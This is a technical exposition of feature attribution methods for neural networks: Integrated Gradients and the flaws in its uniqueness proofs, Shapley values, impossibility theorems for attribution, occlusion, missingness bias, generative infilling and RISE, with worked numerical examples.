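Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Its result depends on whether the constant term, or bias, takes a share too:

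| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias takes no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias takes a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP breaks the axiom on this pair, which is true of the version that assigns no relevance to the bias. The version that does assign relevance to the bias passes here because it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

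Gradients pass because of the chain rule, which makes a derivative independent of the intermediate steps used to compute it. Ratios of finite changes obey no such rule when several inputs meet in one unit. (The inequality printed in the paper has only one intermediate quantity. In that case the differences cancel and the two sides are equal, so it doesn't show the problem.)

The axiom matters in practice because training from different initialisations can produce different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which weights result. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom except where the path runs along a kink, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Occlusion satisfies it because it uses only the network's outputs. Grad-CAM does not in general, because it uses the activations of one internal layer, which may be quite different in an equivalent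 network.

### From cost sharing to the straight line

Many methods satisfy these axioms. To narrow them down, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to an old problem in economics: how to divide the total cost $F(x)$ of a shared project among participants when it depends on their demands $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. The demands correspond to features, the cost to the output, and zero demand from everyone to the baseline.

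One family of solutions chooses a path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output that occurs as that feature moves:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

These are the path methods, and Integrated Gradients is the one with a straight path. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. They then proved that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

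The function $F = x_1 x_2$, on a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, illustrates the symmetry step. The score of $x_1$ is $\int x_2\, dx_1$, the area under the path within the unit square, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The areas sum to 1, as completeness requires. If the path sags below the diagonal, $x_1$ gets less than half. Lerma and Lucas use this picture to show how a curved path breaks symmetry.

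An S-shaped path could still divide the square equally, so the general proof uses a function made to measure. It is flat everywhere except along one stretch where the path lies to one side of the diagonal, and on that stretch the two features get unequal scores. (The function in the 2017 proof has two conflicting values in one region, a mistake that Lerma and Lucas corrected.)

### Aumann-Shapley and Shapley

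With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients is identical to the *Aumann-Shapley* cost-sharing rule, named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 work. The rule is defined by letting all the demands grow from zero to their final sizes in fixed proportions. It averages the cost of adding one more unit of participant $i$'s demand over this growth, and charges participant $i$ that average for each unit.

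The *Shapley value* switches $n$ features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of $n!$ path methods. It also satisfies all the axioms above, so the 2017 uniqueness claim covers only methods that use a single path, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

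They compare Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The straight path consists of the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller coordinate, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ throughout and Integrated Gradients gives scores of $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change from the baseline. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$ and rises to 1 only when $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets the full score of 1. In the other order $x_1$ gets it, so the average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

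Each answer has some merit. $x_1$ limits the output, so making $x_2$ somewhat larger or smaller would change nothing. But removing $x_2$ would reduce the output to 0, and a score of 0 for $x_2$ doesn't reflect that. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Their case against the Shapley value is mainly practical. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 features and $10{,}000!$ orders. Even sampling a few orders at random takes 10,000 runs of the network per order, while Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The partly switched images could also be unlike any in the training data, which may distort the scores.

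### What was wrong with the uniqueness proof

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem covers a much narrower class of functions than neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, the cost of no demand is zero, and more demand never lowers the cost. Friedman also assumes that the cost function is continuously differentiable and that nobody's share is negative. Under these conditions, he proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is an average of *monotone* path methods, in which each feature moves only towards its final value.

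A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores. Once it does, the theorem no longer rules out paths that double back. The counterexample again uses $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The path goes up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and down to $(1, 0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first segment, rises to 1 on the second, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1, and falls back to 0 on the third, which gives $x_2$ a score of −1.

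The scores $(1, -1)$ sum to the total change of 0, and the method also satisfies linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. But no average of monotone path methods can give a negative score here, because increasing either feature never decreases $x_1 x_2$ on the unit square. So the claim that only such averages satisfy the four axioms is false.

The scores are also absurd, because the method assigns −1 to $x_2$ even though $x_2$ has its baseline value and the output has not changed. Suppose that for the input $(1, 1)$ the path first circles the edge of the square $n$ times clockwise and then takes the diagonal. The scores are then $\tfrac12 + n$ and $\tfrac12 - n$, which always sum to 1 but grow in size without limit as $n$ increases.

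Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with one more axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. It says that no score may be negative if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. With this addition, the only methods left are averages of monotone path methods. For smooth functions, the proof relies on the slopes of $F$ being bounded on a bounded region, so that adding a steep enough linear function to $F$ gives a non-decreasing sum. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets one subtract the linear function's scores. They left open whether the original four axioms at least force a method to be an average of path methods, monotone or not. They found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020.

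Lerma and Lucas had already found a fault in the symmetry step. Symmetry preservation applies only to features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For all other features it imposes no condition on the path, which can curve however it likes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple example in which the curve depends on how far each feature has to travel:

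$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

If two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, they have the same exponent and stay equal along the whole path, so the method preserves symmetry. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, \tfrac12)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the exponents are 1 and ¼, so between the endpoints $x_2$ has always completed a larger fraction of its change than $x_1$. The scores are 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each.

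Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without some justification, but they argue that symmetry doesn't justify choosing it. Some later methods deliberately bend the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), for instance, adapts the path to the network and proves that the method preserves symmetry, provided that symmetric features have equal values at every point of the path.

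### Four repaired characterizations

To rule out the curved paths, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add *affine scale invariance*, which requires that changing a feature's units not change the scores. For example, a temperature should get the same score if an engineer rewrites the model to take Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. The curved path above fails this test. If we measure $x_2$ in half-units, the input becomes $(1, 1)$, the model becomes $x_1 x_2 / 2$, and the path becomes straight. The scores then change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

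The axiom forces a path method to use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, rescaled to fit. Symmetry requires a straight line from $(0, \ldots, 0)$ to $(1, \ldots, 1)$, because all the features start equal and end equal, so the path must be straight for every other input and baseline too. Strengthening the symmetry axiom alone would not have been enough, as another counterexample shows.

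Their other three characterizations single out Integrated Gradients among attribution methods in general, without assuming a single path. One relies on *proportionality*, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Investors in a common fund split the return the same way. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, the output is 64. Integrated Gradients divides it proportionally into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining a model.

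*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the slope of $F$ with respect to one feature is nowhere greater than the slope of $G$ with respect to another, the first feature's score per unit of change is not greater either. For example, the slope of $x_1^2 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ and the slope of $2 x_1 x_2 x_3$ with respect to $x_3$ are both $2 x_1 x_2$. If all features go from 0 to 1, $x_1$ in the first function and $x_3$ in the second must therefore get equal scores. Integrated Gradients gives both ⅔, but the Shapley value gives ½ and ⅔.

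The last characterization starts from products of powers. Suppose a model outputs $x^{100}y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the increases of two features from their baselines, and both increases are 2. The output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives half to each feature, since the output is zero if either feature stays at its baseline. Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, 100 to 1. It is the only method that follows this rule and whose scores for ever closer polynomial (Taylor) approximations of a model converge to its scores for the model itself.

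| Distinctive property | Further requirements | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | A single monotone path, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b); for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity | Analytic functions and ReLU networks |
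| Division of products by exponent | Convergence under Taylor approximation | Analytic functions |

*Analytic* functions are those that a power series represents near every point, such as polynomials, sigmoids and softmax. A ReLU network is not analytic because of its kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the results to feed-forward networks that combine analytic layers with ReLUs, which includes those that take maxima. The extension holds wherever the integral exists, so it leaves out paths that run along a kink. (For symmetric monotonicity there is also a version that compares slopes over short intervals, which makes non-decreasing positivity unnecessary.)

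For the division of products, they replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which makes the network analytic. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the scores converge to those of the original network, again provided that the path doesn't run along a kink.

So Integrated Gradients is unique in four different senses. How much this counts in its favour depends on the extra axioms, which are less compelling than the original ones. Completeness and sensitivity (b) are hard to object to, but the Shapley value satisfies them too. The two methods differ on requirements like proportionality, which a user may or may not care about. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best. They note that no cost-sharing method has all the desirable properties, and suggest using the extra axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is appropriate.

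### What a complete score leaves open

People often read attribution scores as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed a little. A bank customer who was refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income would help, a question that researchers call *algorithmic recourse*. A hospital wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray, which would make the watermark a *spurious feature*. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for such questions complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing. (PNAS published the final version in 2024.)

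Four single-feature models are enough to show why. Each has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so every method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of $F(1) - F(0)$.

| Model | Score | Slope between 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $1.25x - 1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $-0.25x + 1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$ | 0 | 1 |

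The top three rows all have a score of 1, but slightly increasing the feature raises the model's output in the first, lowers it in the second and doesn't change it in the third. In the bottom row the score is 0, although the output is just as sensitive to the feature as in the top row. So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score doesn't mean that the output doesn't depend on the feature.

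Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to say whether the output is rising or falling. A user who answers "rising" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ for the model in the top row and $1 - p$ for the model below it. The two probabilities sum to 1 whatever $p$ is, as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin.

The general theorem has the same form. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling". The *specificity* of the test is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that for any test based on a complete and linear score,

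$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and equality is what guessing achieves.

This requires two assumptions. The baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. A black image normally does, except for pixels that are already nearly black. The class of possible models must also include, for each behaviour near the input, models that continue in two linear pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for any piecewise linear behaviour. Linear models don't, and their scores are informative. The proof changes the function outside the neighbourhood so that the score equals any chosen number.

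With several features, the proof also needs a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's score must be the same as it would be for its own function alone. Every path method satisfies this, because for such a model the integral for each feature depends only on where that feature starts and ends. Choosing a different path therefore does not avoid the theorem, and neither does using the Shapley value.

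Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient is a perfect test of whether a differentiable model responds to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. This is compatible with the gradient's failure under saturation, which motivated Integrated Gradients, because the two methods measure different things and neither should be used in place of the other. In the third model in the table, a saturated network, the gradient of 0 describes a small change at the input, and the score of 1 describes the difference from the baseline.

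People make this mistake in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That conclusion was wrong if the model was of the kind in the bottom row.

### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem concerns worst cases over all possible models, but training doesn't produce arbitrary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages. They prove that for the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score has the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases.

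With $n = 2$ and an average over the baselines −0.9 and 0.9, the score is $0.19a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 5.26, while the slope $2a - 1$ is positive whenever $a$ exceeds ½. The signs disagree for 31% of the models. However, the printed result seems to lack a condition on the baselines, such as a mean of zero. With the single baseline 0.9, which satisfies the stated conditions, the score is $0.19a - 0.1$ and the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models. A baseline near the input gives a score that is almost a slope, so sign disagreement comes mainly from distant baselines, which include the usual ones.

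Their experiments on eight standard datasets, both tables and images, are more relevant to practice. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the scores predicted the change. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the usual way of estimating Shapley values, were close to random guessing on both recourse and spurious features.

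On simple tabular data, local methods such as the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input) could do better. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The tabular results are strong evidence that the problem also occurs outside contrived functions. The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps, because the features were single pixels and people usually read a heat map by regions. Changing one pixel also hardly affects a classifier, and for small shifts Bilodeau and colleagues ran into the limits of floating-point precision. The theorem extends to groups of features, but this experiment did not test them.

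Completeness and linearity are compatible, and Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the theorem when they summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. The models constructed in the proof get the same score from every complete and linear method, so the difficulty there is not disagreement. Sarpong and Commey's broader conclusion, that an attribution means something only relative to stated assumptions such as the baseline, fits the theorem better.

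*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves something closer to that summary, but about a different problem. It argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the *Rashomon property*, the existence of equally good models that rely on different features, and a version of the proof has been checked with the proof assistant Lean. Bilodeau and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and ask what its scores reveal about it.

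They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model many times. For the four models above, two runs are enough, at 0.9 and 1.1. The output rises by 0.2 in the top and bottom rows, falls by 0.2 in the second and stays at 1 in the third. In more complicated models, the user has to choose which changes to try and how many, and the answer covers only those changes.

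For an image, the number of possible queries is also a problem. Raising and lowering each of the 150,528 values in a colour image would take about 300,000 runs and would still test only one value at a time. In practice, the user has to decide beforehand which parts of the image to change together and what to replace them with.

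## What does occlusion measure?

Occlusion makes both choices in a simple way: the parts are rectangular windows, and the replacement is a fixed baseline value. Write $x_{\setminus p}$ for the input with every value in window $p$ set to its baseline value. The score of the window is

$$a_p = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus p}).$$

The score is positive if covering the window lowers the output and negative if covering it raises the output. Occlusion also works on models without usable gradients, such as decision trees.

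### From windows to a heat map

The user chooses the size of the window and the *stride*, the number of pixels the window moves at each step. The window starts in a corner of the image. The program replaces the pixels under it, runs the network and records the drop in the output. It then moves the window by one stride and repeats this until the window has covered the whole image. If a full window does not fit at the far edge, Captum crops it.

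This gives one score per window, but a heat map needs one per pixel. When the stride is smaller than the window, neighbouring windows overlap, and Captum gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that covered it. (Captum rejects a stride larger than the window, which would skip some pixels.)

Averaging window scores can give a nonzero score to a pixel that has no influence on the output. Suppose a row has four pixels, all equal to 1, and the model's output is the value of the second pixel. With a baseline of 0, windows two pixels wide and a stride of one, the three windows score 1, 1 and 0, so the pixels get 1, 1, ½ and 0. The first pixel has no influence on the output, but it shares the top score because the only window that covers it also covers the second pixel. Occluding by windows therefore violates sensitivity (b), which requires a score of zero for such a pixel, although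 occluding one feature at a time satisfies it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves the related result that, with windows, a pixel's score can include a joint effect of other pixels in which it has no part.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a version that sums the window scores instead of averaging them. In the example, the sums are 1, 2, 1 and 0, which correctly ranks the second pixel highest. But fewer windows cover the pixels near the edge, so their sums tend to be smaller for reasons unrelated to the model. If the output were the value of the first pixel, the sums would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, which ties the first two pixels, and only the averages (1, ½, 0 and 0) would rank the first pixel highest.

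### Zeiler and Fergus's grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square over three test images and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position, so low values on their maps mark the important places.

In one picture of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible.

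In the other two pictures, Zeiler and Fergus compared the output with the network's strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. In the picture of a car, that feature map responded to the text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In the picture of a dog among several faces, the feature map responded to the faces, but the output depended on the dog. So a strong activation does not imply a strong influence on the prediction, and occlusion can distinguish the two.

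They concluded that the model does locate objects. Three pictures are not many, but the maps support this for those three.

Occlusion can also measure changes in quantities other than the output. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and checked whether the same activations rose and fell each time. In the fifth layer, the inconsistency score was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for random places. Covering the left eye affected that layer in a fairly similar way across the dogs, although nobody had trained the network to recognise eyes.

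### Agreement on additive models

On a linear model, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give each feature the same score if each window contains one feature and both methods use the same baseline. A larger window's occlusion score is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores inside it.

They also agree on any model of the form $f_1(x_1) + \cdots + f_n(x_n)$, even if the individual functions are nonlinear. Both give feature $i$ a score of $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$. The methods can therefore disagree only when features *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

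With two features, the interaction is

$$J = F(x_1, x_2) - F(x_1, x'_2) - F(x'_1, x_2) + F(x'_1, x'_2),$$

and a little algebra shows that the occlusion scores sum to $F(x) - F(x') + J$. They satisfy completeness only when $J = 0$. Here are three functions for which it isn't, all with baseline $(0, 0)$:

| Function and input | Both present | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | $J$ | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
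|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ at $(3, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The output is 0 in every row when neither feature is present, so the total to explain is always 1.

### Three disagreements

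In the ReLU network of the top row, $x_2$ suppresses the output. Covering $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and covering $x_2$ raises it from 1 to 2, so their scores are 1 and −1. Each score correctly measures how much the output would fall if that feature alone were missing. The scores sum to 0 because the effects of the two removals overlap. On its own, $x_1$ would contribute 2, but $x_2$ already cancels half of that, so covering $x_1$ removes only the remaining 1. Integrated Gradients instead divides the output's rise from 0 to 1 between the two features.

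For the minimum, covering either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. These scores are right for an engineer who wants to know which sensors a system can't do without. They can't be used to divide credit for the output, because they add up to 2.

The bottom row is the earlier example in which either feature is enough, so both score 0. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but that doesn't mean the model ignores both. The same can happen with a photograph of two cats if one cat is enough for the label. Covering either cat leaves the output high, so the heat map may be blank on both.

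Occlusion therefore measures whether a feature is necessary, given that everything else is present. Starting from the baseline and adding one feature at a time instead measures whether a feature is sufficient by itself. This gives 1 to each feature in the bottom row and 0 to each feature of the minimum, the reverse of the occlusion scores.

The two methods also amount to averaging gradients along different paths. As Ancona and colleagues point out, the occlusion score of a single feature equals its value times its average partial derivative as that feature alone goes from zero to that value. For the function in the bottom row, the score of $x_1$ depends on the line from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, where the output is saturated and the slope is zero. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, which crosses the region where the output is still rising. Occlusion uses a separate line for each feature,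 so there is no common path to make the scores add up.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) classifies one-feature occlusion as a method "without interaction". This is compatible with the table above because the framework expands the model around a point where all the other features already have their actual values. For the minimum, this point is $(0, 3)$. From there the output rises one for one with $x_1$, so the expansion counts the whole joint effect as the effect of $x_1$ alone. Relative to the baseline $(0, 0)$, occlusion counts the interaction in full, once for each feature.

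Occlusion uses only those orders in the Shapley average in which the feature comes last. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe it as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single case. They add that the estimate is unbiased if the features inside the window are independent of those outside. If they mean statistical independence, this isn't enough. Neither calculation uses any data, so the minimum has occlusion scores of $(1, 1)$ and Shapley values of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ whatever the data distribution. The estimate is exact when the model has no interactions between the features inside the window and those outside.

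### Window size

Neighbouring pixels in an image usually carry much the same information, so covering one pixel of a dog's ear removes little information about the ear. Ancona and colleagues occluded an image with grey squares of several sizes, and only the bigger squares gave a map that focused on the main subject. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) similarly observe in *RISE* that a good classifier can usually fill in the details of a tiny blurred region from its surroundings.

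A window can reveal redundant evidence only if it covers all of it at once. Suppose that in a row of six pixels, all equal to 1, the output is 1 as long as the second or the fourth pixel is present, and 0 otherwise. Windows one or two pixels wide never cover both, so every score is 0. With windows three pixels wide and a stride of one, the window over pixels 2 to 4 scores 1 and the others score 0. After averaging, the six pixels get

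$$0,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ 0,\ 0.$$

The larger window reveals the evidence, but the third pixel, which doesn't affect the output, scores as high as the fourth. The second pixel scores higher than the fourth only because it is nearer the edge, so fewer windows cover it.

Large windows also blur the map. A 64 × 64 pixel window covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image, and any evidence inside it raises the scores of pixels up to 63 pixels away. If the redundant regions are far apart, like the two cats, a rectangle that covers both must also cover everything between them. Trying several window sizes is sensible, because a region that matters only at the larger sizes probably contains redundant evidence.

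### When the window itself changes the prediction

All these calculations assume that the baseline value stands for absence. The out-of-distribution objection is that the output may fall either because the network lost the evidence under the square or because it responded to the square itself, which is probably unlike anything in the training data.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much such replacements distort predictions, an effect called *missingness bias*. It compares ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a *vision transformer* of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, or *token*, that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can leave out part of the input without filling in replacement values, unlike in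 a convolutional network.

Using 10,000 ImageNet images, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. As they removed more of each image, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes. The ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, for example, probably because of the black squares.

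The ResNet's label also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important evidence can't be the main reason for the change. With a quarter of the image covered, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer kept its label much longer, and when it did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours instead of black gave much the same results for the ResNet. Blurring them reduced the bias, but some of a region's contents are still visible after blurring.

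This comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed. Jain and colleagues separated the two effects by blacking out patches for the transformer too. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so a good part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast in example images that ResNet-50 misclassified after masking, but that transformers still classified correctly after discarding the tokens.

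Transformers can have this problem too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

The bias affects explanations too. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which here removes random sets of patches, with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-scoring patches under different colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen patches would. The transformer's explanations could not vary in this way, because dropping tokens requires no fill colour.

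It is less clear how far these results apply to occlusion with a single window. The worst effects appear when masks cover a quarter or half of the image, as LIME's do, whereas the 15×15-pixel window in PyTorch's tutorial covers less than half a percent. In the picture of the pomeranian, the label stayed the same for most positions of the grey square. But Jain and colleagues found bias at every patch size they tried, though less at very large sizes. An occlusion map also records changes in a score, which a square can shift without changing the label. A uniform shift would not affect the ranking, but a black square changes the picture more on snow than on a dark coat.

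Retraining the network on images with missing patches largely removed the ResNet's bias in Jain and colleagues' tests. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may use different features from the original.

### Filling the hole with something plausible

Another remedy is to replace the region with something that could have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the output without region $p$ as an average over its possible contents:

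$$P(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_p \sim p(\hat{x}_p \mid x_{\text{rest}})}\big[P_c(\hat{x}_p, x_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}_p$ is a sample of what the region might contain given the rest of the image, generated by a network trained to complete pictures. An earlier method, Prediction Difference Analysis, takes such an average for one patch at a time. Chang and colleagues instead search over whole masks, so they can remove separate regions together. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being removed, draws random masks, fills the gaps and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. This takes about a minute per image on one GPU.

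FIDO can search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score, or for the smallest region that keeps the score high when FIDO fills in everything else. Chang and colleagues searched for the region to keep, because searching for the region to remove produced more artefacts. They suspect that lowering one class's score is too easy, since any of the other 999 classes can take its place. But the region to keep is one that is sufficient for a high score, so these maps don't measure the same thing as occlusion. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the search could keep either feature and drop the other.

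In a test on 1,971 images, a smaller share of the map fell outside the object's bounding box with the strongest generative network than with grey, blurred or random fills. This is good evidence of fewer artefacts only if the classifier relied on the object rather than its background. On 1,533 images, FIDO also needed fewer pixels to lower the class score by a given amount. That test filled the pixels with the same generative network that FIDO used, which Chang and colleagues concede may have helped it. But versions of FIDO that used other context-dependent fills also beat the cruder fills on this test, so the match doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage.

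Realistic infilling can miss a feature the model uses, even when the generative network is perfect. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and the model is $F = x_1$. Given $x_2$, the only plausible replacement for $x_1$ is its original value, so covering $x_1$ changes nothing and it scores 0, although it is the only input the model uses. With a fixed baseline of 0 and an input of $(1, 1)$, it would score 1. Infilling measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the image. An unrealistic replacement may be better for finding out whether the model uses the region at all.

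*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generative fills regularise the image too much. It keeps FIDO's search but fills the gaps with *knockoffs*, artificial features that mimic the correlations among real features without using the label.

### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, keeps the crude replacement and changes the masks. It covers many random parts of the image at once, and the score of a pixel is the average output over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

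$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its mask value, so hidden pixels go to zero. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues started with a 7 by 7 grid, switched each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, which might themselves affect the classifier. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

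Because a mask can hide two distant regions together, RISE can detect redundancy that a single window misses. With the three functions in the table, and each feature visible half the time, the scores are:

| Function | RISE score of $x_1$ | RISE score of $x_2$ | RISE score of an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
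| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both features in the bottom row now score above an irrelevant one. But zero no longer means "no effect", because a RISE score is an average output, not a difference. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) likewise describes the score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. In the top row, $x_2$ has a positive score although it lowers the output, which is clear only when its score is compared with the 0.75. Subtracting the average output when a feature is hidden from that feature's score would give 1.5 and −0.5 for that row, the same as Integrated Gradients.

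Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding window 64 pixels square on ImageNet. The deletion test blacks out the highest-scored pixels first, and a lower result is better. For ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sliding window 0.142. In the insertion test, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.727 and the sliding window 0.662. RISE also helped to explain a mistake by showing that ResNet-50's evidence for "cow" in a photograph of sheep came from a black sheep. RISE's maps are sometimes noisy because a few thousand masks are a small sample of the possible ones.

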